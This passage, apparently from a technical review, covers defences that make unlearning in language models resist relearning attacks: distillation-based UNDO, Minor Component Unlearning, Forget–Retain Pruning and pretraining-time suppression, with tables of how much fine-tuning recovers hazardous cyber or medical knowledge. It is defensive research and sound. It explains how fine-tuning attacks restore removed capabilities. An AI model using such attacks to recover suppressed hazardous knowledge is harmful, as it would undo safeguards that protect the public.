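Lee and colleagues first tested whether matching a retrained model's outputs is enough for robust unlearning. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the outputs almost matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it far faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same when the skill to be forgotten was multiplication and division.

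A possible defence is to unlearn first and then use distillation, which trains a new network with random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learns the model's behaviour but picks up little of the knowledge that the model only suppresses.

Since this takes nearly as much computation as training from scratch, Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO, a version that needs less. It shrinks the unlearned weights, adds noise, and repairs the damage by distillation. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. They attacked each model for up to 500 steps at several learning rates, and used whichever rate recovered the most. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

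UNDO's results were weaker with a 2-billion-parameter model on WMDP. It improved resistance across seven kinds of attack, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related design that repeatedly mixes the trained weights with random ones to delay relearning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents impossibility results for defences that rely on slowing the attacker's training.

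### Choosing what to change

Two defences from 2026 try to put the changes where further training will not undo them.

Xiao and colleagues look at the directions in which a model's internal representations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes those, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. Their theory treats the network as approximately linear and predicts that the share reversed after T steps, in a direction with variance v, is about

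1 − e^(−cvT)

for some constant c. If 95% of the change is reversed in a direction with a variance of 1, only 3% is reversed in one with a variance of 0.01. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the representation before it calculates the unlearning loss.

The attack fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forget set, and the other 20% was held out for testing so that the attack couldn't simply teach the test answers. The table gives accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model scored 57.6% before unlearning, and guessing would score 25%. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates.

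| Method | Before the attack (%) | After the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Adding MCU to RMU made almost no difference, so MCU seems to need CIR. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the attack raised the score by 5.7 points, down from 17.0, but half of that improvement comes from a higher score before the attack. The drop in the score after the attack, from 37.2% to 31.6%, is the better measure. The linear theory explains why minor directions might resist the attack, but gives no bound for the real network.

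Chen and colleagues ask which weights have changed. During fine-tuning, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. If retained text hardly activates that input, training on retained text will hardly change the weight, so a deletion in that weight should last. The argument is weaker when the attacker also has examples of the forgotten text, because those activate the input.

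They turn this into a score, the forget–retain alignment gap, which is high if unlearning mainly changed weights that matter more for forgotten text than for retained text. Across 30 working models, the score's rank correlation with the amount an attack recovered was −0.78, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The correlation for the distance between the original and unlearned weights was only −0.36. When they left out the models made with their own defence, the score still predicted recovery well (−0.74), while the correlation for distance weakened to −0.10.

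That defence, Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP), sets the chosen weights to zero. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on retained examples, forgotten examples or both. These are averages over the three attacks:

| Method | Extraction strength after the attack | General usefulness after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.072 | 0.591 |
| RMU | 0.525 | 0.594 |
| NPO | 0.248 | 0.583 |
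| FRP, strongest setting | 0.085 | 0.444 |
| FRP, milder setting | 0.157 | 0.517 |

At its strongest, FRP came close to the retrained model in these tests, but it greatly reduced the unlearned model's usefulness. On a 14-billion-parameter model, where the attack used only retained data, it also reduced general knowledge more than the alternatives did.

### Suppression during pretraining

The largest measured gain comes from a method applied from the start of training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models from scratch while trying to suppress medical knowledge. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents.

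For the attack, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They chose the learning rate and schedule that reached this level with the fewest tokens. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering + RMU | Filtering + suppression |
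|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression raised the effort an attacker needed to 20.36 times that needed with filtering alone, with little effect on predictions of general text. This advantage grew with model size, while RMU, applied after training, required about as much attacker effort as filtering at every size.

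The 2.09 million tokens are still only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion that the largest model was trained on. On medical questions, that model's advantage over one trained with a finer, word-by-word filter had also disappeared by the end of the longest attack, which used 0.08% of the largest model's training token count. The token counts are the lowest that Glarou and Jaggi found, and a better attack could lower them. Rescaling is an obvious thing to try, since it changed the order of the Deep Ignorance models without extra data.
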